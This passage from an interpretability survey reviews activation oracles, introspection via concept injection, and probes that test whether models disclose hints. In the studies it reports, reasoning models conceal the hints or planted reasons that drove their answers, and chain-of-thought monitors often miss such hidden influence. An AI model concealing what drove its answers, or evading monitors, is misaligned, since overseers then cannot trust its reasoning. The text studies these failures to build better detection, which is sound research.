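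These are the results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The linear probe predicts a numerical summary of the conversation from the same hidden state.

| Evidence | Score against other conversations | Score against altered accounts | Floor | Gain | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Autoencoder's description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
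| Hidden state, through a linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The descriptions usually identified the right conversation but barely helped distinguish a true account from a nearly true one. With Gemma-3-12B, the gain was higher, at about 25%, but still far below the transcript's. A private code between the verbalizer and its reconstructor is not the main reason the descriptions helped so little. For Qwen, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer distinguished true accounts from altered ones no better than a reconstructor from Gemma's autoencoder. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

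Some of the missing detail may not have been easy to read from that one state, since the linear probe did little better. The transcript's near-perfect score is also partly a result of the test's design, because a judge that had the transcript had already filtered out unsuitable alternatives. Even so, it is about right to trust a description on the theme and doubt it on the details.

### Activation oracles

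An activation oracle answers questions about a hidden state. It is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, with the state inserted at a placeholder in its prompt. Researchers train it on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained or which words came before the state. Its answers are therefore predictions of the correct answer, and their reliability on a new kind of question depends on how well this training generalises.

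In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) point out that an oracle reads the state and answers the question in one step, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether it failed to read the information or failed to use it. A correct answer is ambiguous too, because an oracle asked which planet has the shortest day might answer "Jupiter" from its own knowledge, without reading anything from the state.

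In tests on short texts, the oracle for Llama 3.1 8B received only the hidden state at the last token. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.38 on questions about the gist and 0.47 on questions about details. Zhao and colleagues obtained higher scores, 0.59 and 0.62, by training one model to rebuild the original text from the state and having a separate model answer from that text alone, though the training reward had used the same kind of questions. Separating the two steps makes them easier to check. However, the method is less informative about causes, because even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt would not show which parts of it the original model used.

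In Denamganaï's line-ups, an oracle's description gave the judge a gain of 19% for Gemma, while the logit lens gave at most 7%. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text." and not the candidate accounts, so a more specific question might have worked better.

### The model's own report

A model's report about its own hidden states is also a readout, since the model produces it from those states, but it is hard to check without knowing what they contain. In concept injection, an experimenter controls part of what they contain by adding a vector for a concept such as "bread". The experimenter tells the model that this happens on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in 2025 that Claude models sometimes answer both questions correctly.

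In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The rates depended heavily on the layer. The table gives the rate at the best layer for each measure, counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
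| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but with only 30 and 50 such trials, the true rate of false reports could be several per cent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the experimenters had injected. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words with no connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

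On this account, the correct names come from steering. Adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", whether or not it has recognised anything. The model named the concept much less often when the experimenters stopped the injection before the answer began. Naming succeeded more often in an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, where Sonnet 4.5 identified the injected concept in most trials. But they had begun its answer for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the experiment did not test whether it would notice one.

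### Does the injection just make the model say yes?

An injected vector might make a model answer yes to anything. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with simple questions whose answer is clearly no, but more with questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the layers where this was rare, it still claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported an injected thought more often than either, so a bias towards yes probably explains some but not all of the detections at that layer.

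Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, responded by examining the model's internals. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, then for any two concepts A and B, at most one of A minus B and B minus A should trigger it when injected. In Gemma 3 27B, both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model could usually detect. One direction accounted for a good part of the effect, since swapping a concept's component along it lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything else lowered it about as much, to 44.4%. They also found that noticing an injection and naming the injected concept depend on largely different mechanisms, with naming in later layers, which fits the results from Qwen and Llama.

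A model's "no" answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because late layers seem to suppress a signal that is already there. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the logit lens often showed "yes" gaining on "no" in the middle layers, even when the model went on to answer "no".

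Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in the original design, "someone altered my hidden states" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model's "yes" could mean either. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models' reports therefore seem to reflect unusual states in general. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did.

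A model's statement that a hint influenced its answer could have the same weakness, because an unexpected hint in the prompt may make the model's state unusual whether or not the hint changes the answer.

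## Testing readouts on hints whose effect is known

Researchers can delete a hint and run the model again, so they can use hints to test readouts on premise 4, that the effect reaches the answer in this run, and premise 5, that the answer would otherwise have been different.

The experimenter asks a model a question without a hint, asks it again with a hint toward an option it didn't choose, and keeps the runs where the model switches to that option. The experimenter then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

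### How often models disclose a hint

Hong and colleagues found disclosure rates of under 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which reason briefly. They also tested Qwen3-8B in a mode where it writes a long reasoning trace before its reply. In the runs where their probe indicated that the hint had an influence, the full output mentioned the hint 91% to 93% of the time, but the reply after the trace did so only 24% to 41% of the time.

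However, mentioning a hint is weak evidence that it influenced the answer. Hong and colleagues used a language model to judge the outputs, and it counted any sign that the tested model had noticed the hint as a mention, including telling the user that the suggestion was wrong. About nine in ten of the full outputs that mentioned the hint came from runs where the probe found no influence.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compares two ways of biasing seven reasoning models. In one, the prompt contained a casual, irrelevant remark, such as one about an airline's labour practices. In the other, the user told the model to act on the same detail and hide that it had done so. When the bias changed the behaviour, a second model that had been told what to look for checked the reasoning. It detected the explicit instruction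 in 60% to 94% of cases. With the casual remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. The hint in the planet question is closer to the casual remark.

An experimenter can also plant a hint in the model's reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an item it almost always includes, such as Einstein. Some of the planted sentences gave a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, while others expressed hatred of humans. The experimenters then asked the model why the item was missing.

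| Model | Item listed, nothing planted | Item listed, mild reason | Item listed, hateful reason | Disclosed mild reason | Disclosed hateful reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models almost never left the item out without the planted sentence, so that sentence was a but-for cause of almost every omission. The disclosure rates are harder to interpret because they appear to cover every run with a planted sentence, including those where the item stayed on the list. If no run where the item stayed counted as a disclosure, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the mild reason in about 63% of the runs where it left the item out. The same correction raises its rate for the hateful reason to only about 7%, so the models did largely conceal the hateful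 reasons.

### Two labels for the same pair of runs

To train or test a hint probe, a researcher has to turn each pair of runs into a label. An influence label is yes if the hint raised the probability of the hinted option by more than a set amount. A but-for label is yes if the answer changed to the hinted option. The labels can disagree even when the hint has the same influence on the answer score every time. Suppose that only B and C are plausible and that the hint always adds 1.8 to the score for C over B:

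| Score without the hint | Probability of C without the hint | Probability of C with the hint | Rise above 0.1? | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 1.8% | 10.0% | no | no |
| −3.0 | 4.7% | 23.1% | yes | no |
| −0.7 | 33.2% | 75.0% | yes | yes |
| +0.4 | 59.9% | 90.0% | yes | no |
| +3.0 | 95.3% | 99.2% | no | no |

A threshold on probability favours questions where the model was already undecided, because the same change in the answer score moves the probability most when the probability is near 50%. It can also miss a switch. If the score goes from −0.1 to +0.1, the answer changes but the probability of C rises by only 5 points. A threshold on the answer score would avoid the bias towards undecided questions but could still miss switches, since even a tiny influence can flip a close decision.

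Both labels become unreliable when the model samples its words at random. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave two models maths problems, and when a model got one wrong, they asked again with a hint for the correct answer. They kept the runs where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. But the models solved 59% of these problems on another attempt without the hint, so many of the switches could have happened by chance. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that their label describes one pair of sampled runs and does not show that the model needed the hint. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the model always pick the highest-scoring token, or by comparing answer rates with and without the hint over many samples.

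### What a probe at the answer letter may learn

Hong and colleagues describe their probe's label in two ways. In their technical details, the label is yes if the probability of the hinted option rose by more than 0.1, but elsewhere it is yes if the model switched to the hinted option. Their main description also says the probe reads the model's state at the last token of the hint sentence, while the technical details say it reads the state at the answer letter.

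The position matters because the model computes the state at the letter only after choosing that letter. Nothing in that state can have caused the choice, although it may contain a record of the cause.

A probe at the answer letter could also succeed by checking whether the answer matches the hint. All the hints in this experiment pointed to wrong options, so a model that gave the hinted answer had usually switched to it, though sometimes it would have made the same mistake without the hint. Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.7% of questions correctly without a hint. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the hinted option about 10% of the time even without the hint. The rule "yes if the answer matches the hint" would then agree with the switch label on about 90% of questions, almost as often as the probe does.

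| Model | Correct without a hint | Rule's estimated agreement with the switch label | Probe's agreement with the switch label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 90% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 92% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 94% | 95.9% |

The estimates ignore sampling noise, and the probe figures are the best of three runs. These results don't prove that the probe uses this rule, but anyone who claims that it detects more than the rule does should first compare the two.

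The probe might instead detect low confidence, since an undecided model is easier to sway, or a wrong answer, since every switch to the hinted option produced one. In their multiplication task, Hong and colleagues found that the probe was not just detecting correctness, since it gave higher scores to wrong answers the model had derived from its written steps than to correct answers it had recalled. They report no comparable control for hints.

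### Hints that agree with the model's own answer

Denamganaï designed an experiment in which the answer matches the hint whether or not the hint was decisive. Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 questions from MMLU and 100 from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model answered with a single letter, without written reasoning, and always picked its highest-scoring token, so sampling noise could not affect the labels.

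Each question also appeared with four kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata listing an answer, code from a hidden grading function, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the model chose that option 15 to 35 percentage points more often than without a hint.

For each hint that made the model switch, Denamganaï wrote a control prompt with the same question and the same kind of hint, but pointing to the answer the model had given without a hint. The model kept that answer at least 95% of the time. In both prompts, the hint names a letter and the model answers with that letter, but the hint is a but-for cause only in the prompt where the model switched. In the control, the hint may also have been enough by itself, so the answer may be overdetermined. The but-for label doesn't measure influence, because the hint could have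 raised the letter's score in both prompts.

A linear probe on the state just before the answer letter separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU and 0.72 on WMDP. Denamganaï chose this position because it gave the highest AUROC of the nine he tested, so these figures are slightly inflated. But he used the same position for Gemma 3 12B, where the probe did better, with 0.87 on MMLU and 0.76 on WMDP.

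The probe for Qwen reached only 0.59 on both question sets when applied at the answer letter. This result would be expected if much of the success of Hong and colleagues' probe came from matching the answer to the hint, although they used a different model and different labels.

### The shortcut through the correct answers

Denamganaï points out that someone who knew the correct answers could do well at this task without knowing anything about the model. Hints that caused a switch always pointed to a wrong option. Hints in the control prompts pointed to the model's own answer, which was often correct. That person could therefore label a hint decisive whenever it pointed to a wrong option.

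On MMLU, this rule correctly classifies all 95 switches and 60 of the 95 controls, giving an AUROC of 0.82. On WMDP, its AUROC is 0.76. Both are higher than the probe's AUROCs for Qwen, so the probe's results on the full sets could come entirely from information about which answers are correct.

To remove the shortcut, Denamganaï scored two subsets of the prompts in which the hinted option was wrong. The first keeps all 194 switches and the 83 controls where the model's own answer was wrong. A rule based on the shortcut classifies every prompt in this subset the same way, so it scores 0.5 when switches and controls have equal weight. The second subset keeps only questions that the model got wrong without a hint. Its switches and controls come from the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't separate them either.

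The probe reached 0.84 on the MMLU part of the second subset, so it must have detected something other than whether the hinted option was correct. But this result comes from 70 prompts based on just 14 questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.96.

The probe might still be detecting the model's confidence. When a hint overturns the model's choice, the hint and the model's preference support different options, whereas in the controls they support the same one. The gap between the top two letter scores might therefore distinguish the two kinds of prompt without a probe. Denamganaï reports no comparison with this gap. If the gap did as well as the probe, the probe would still be a useful detector, but it would provide no information beyond the model's visible scores.

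### Verbal readouts of the same states

Denamganaï also tested whether verbal readouts of these states could help a judge. The judge saw two accounts of a run, one claiming that the hint drove the answer and the other that the answer was the model's own, and had to pick the true one. These are the gains for Qwen with the shortcut removed, on the same scale as in his line-ups (0% means that the evidence didn't help):

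| Judge and evidence | Gain, all wrong hints | Gain, only questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the autoencoder's description | −0.3% | 6.0% |
| Small text-comparison model reading the autoencoder's description | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Language model reading the prompt | 17.1% | 20.7% |

The prompt was more useful than the description, perhaps because the judge could guess from it how likely the model was to follow the hint. None of the gains in the last column was statistically significant, and for Gemma the prompt gained only 4% across all wrong hints. The logit lens and the activation oracle did no better than the autoencoder, with gains of at most 5%.

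None of the autoencoder's descriptions of the models' states just before the answer (465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma) mentioned a hint. They described the question and that the model was about to answer. Descriptions of Qwen's state at the end of the hint did mention the hint's content, whether or not the hint was decisive.

This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labels for this distinction, while the autoencoder and the oracle had no training on it. Still, an auditor who did not already suspect a hint would not have found one by reading the descriptions at the answer position.

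### Detecting unfaithful explanations

Other studies use readouts to predict whether a model's written explanation is faithful. Angdembay and colleagues analysed FaithCoT-Bench, for which human experts labelled about 1,300 explanations from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They found that 69% of the unfaithful explanations accompanied wrong answers. Calling an explanation unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70, and no automatic metric they tested did better. A language model acting as judge reached 0.78.

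They then tested the detectors separately on correct and wrong answers. On correct answers, the better metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67 and the judge scored 0.83. On wrong answers, which included most of the unfaithful explanations, no metric was detectably better than chance. The judge fell to 0.68 but was still better than chance, as was a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.67.

One standard metric had an AUROC of only 0.35, which is worse than chance. It deletes individual steps from the reasoning and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that a faithful explanation contains steps the answer depends on. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when a step is missing. The metric is a but-for test of each step, so it can fail when the remaining steps are enough to produce the answer.

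They also trained probes on the maths problems with hints, to distinguish cases where the model switched its answer without mentioning the hint from correct answers it gave without a hint. These probes scored 0.752 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.835 for Qwen2.5-7B, but a probe on the question alone scored 0.646 for Llama, and a text classifier scored 0.751 for Qwen. The switches came from problems the model had first got wrong, while the other answers came from problems it had solved, so difficulty could explain much of the probes' success.

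VERITAS, a method from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follows the hidden states over the course of an explanation:

1. Run a model on a question and its explanation, and save the states at sentence and clause boundaries. Divide the explanation into five stages.
2. At each layer and stage, find the average difference between the states for faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same question.
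3. Find the words whose Jacobian lens directions align most closely with that difference.
4. For a new explanation, measure how strongly its states align with those words and how this changes across layers and stages. Use these measurements in a linear classifier.

Across five datasets, the mean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful explanations) was .749 using states from Qwen3-4B, compared with .655 for the best competing method for that model. Using states from Llama 3.1 8B, it was .737, compared with .644 for the best competing method.

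Four of the datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, where VERITAS averaged about .72 and .70. The rule that only checks whether the answer is wrong scores about .70 on the same collection, although that figure pools the four datasets. This is both its AUROC and its balanced accuracy, since the two are equal for a yes-or-no rule. VERITAS doesn't receive the correct answers, but its classifier might still be detecting signs of a mistake.

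In the fifth dataset, every answer follows a misleading hint, and the label records whether the explanation acknowledges the hint. VERITAS did best, at .852 and .884, but it was predicting that acknowledgment, not whether the hint caused the answer. Ten other models wrote the explanations, and Wang and colleagues recorded the states of Qwen or Llama as it processed the finished text, so those states can't show what happened inside the model that gave the answer. The study's baselines include small language models used as judges, but no classifier trained on the words of the explanation.

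These detectors all predict a label. No experiment on them changes the states that a hint classifier reads, so even perfect scores would leave premises 3 and 4 untested.

### A full test of a hint probe

Suppose a researcher has a probe meant to detect when a hint is decisive. The model answers each question immediately with its highest-scoring letter, and the probe reads a middle layer at the last position before the answer. For the planet question, two prompts could differ only in their last sentence, which is "I think the answer is C" in one and "I think the question is hard" in the other. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records every option's score.

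The test needs three groups of hinted runs:

| Model's answer without the hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Is the hint a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | C | yes |
| B | C | B | no |
| C | C | C | no |

A probe that only detects whether the answer matches the hint can't distinguish the first group from the third, and one that only detects disagreement between the hint and the model's own choice can't distinguish the first from the second. The hinted option should be correct equally often in every group, so that a probe can't tell the groups apart by detecting whether that option is correct.

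The researcher then compares the probe with three baselines: a classifier that uses only the prompt's text, the matching rule, and the gap between the top two letter scores. The researcher should test all four on new questions and unfamiliar wordings of the hint. If the probe does better than the baselines, it detects something they miss. A probe fitted to shuffled labels should perform at chance.

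Next, the researcher erases the probe's direction from the hinted run and checks whether the answer score moves towards its value without the hint. Erasing random directions that account for as much variation between prompts should have a smaller effect. The researcher also erases the probe's direction on prompts without a hint. If the score for C falls there too, the direction simply supports the answer C, whether or not the prompt contains a hint.

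Patching gives a more precise prediction because the score without the hint is known. In the planet question, the score for C over B is +1.1 with the hint and −0.7 without it, so the hint's influence is 1.8 points. Suppose that copying the whole state from the run without the hint lowers the score to −0.5. This state then accounts for 1.6 of the 1.8 points. If copying only the part along the probe's direction lowers the score to +0.2, that part accounts for 0.9 points, or half of the influence, but the model still answers C. Copying only the part along a random direction should leave the score close to +1.1.

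The researcher can also copy the state from a run where the hint recommends D. If the direction carries the recommended option, the score for D should rise. Damaging the state would be unlikely to raise that score in particular.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used predictions of this kind to test written reasoning. Qwen3-4B followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. After working out which final answer should follow, the researchers replaced the model's states at one written result with states from a run that had reached a different result. The model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same states at a random position. Replacing states after the model had given its answer never changed the answer.

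Editing the written result gave a higher rate, 88.2%. A text-only test would therefore have suggested a stronger dependence on the states at that position. The tasks were artificial, but the method of predicting a specific new answer would suit hints well.

When the hint agrees with the model's own answer, that answer may be overdetermined, so these cases also need patching in the other direction. The researcher can copy the hint's part of the state into a run where the model prefers B. If the answer changes to C, the inserted information was enough to change it in that run.

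Different patterns of results support different conclusions:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than the simple baselines | It may be detecting a shortcut |
| The probe beats them, but erasure and patching have no more effect than random controls | It is a useful detector, but there is no evidence that the model uses its direction |
| Patching the whole state removes the hint's influence, but patching the probe's direction does not | The influence passes through this state, mainly outside the probe's direction |
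| Patching the probe's direction moves the score towards its value without the hint, but the letter stays the same | The direction carries part of the influence in this run |
| Patching the probe's direction restores the answer given without the hint, and random controls do not | The answer depended on the hint's effect on this part of the state |

As with DAS, any excess over the effect of patching the whole state is not extra evidence for the direction.

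A probe can be right about the hint even if the intervention fails, because the probe may be reading an accurate record that the model doesn't use, like the spare copies of a and b in the toy network.

The five studies have taken different parts of this test:

| Study | Run without the hint | Text-only comparison | Hint agrees with the model's own answer | Intervention on the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
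| Hong and colleagues | yes | none reported for hints | not tested separately | none on the hint probe's states |
| Denamganaï | yes | judges reading the prompt, and the correct-answer rule | yes | none |
| Angdembay and colleagues | yes, with random sampling | question-only probes and text classifiers | no | steering along a different probe's direction |
| Wang and colleagues | not used for the labels | language-model judges | no | none |
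| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | no hints | editing the written steps | no hints | patching written steps, with random controls |

None of these studies erases the direction of a hint probe or patches along it. Denamganaï's prompts would be a good place to start, because the model answers in one step and the probe reads the state just before the answer letter. Hints that the model ignored and correct hints that made it switch its answer would need to be added.
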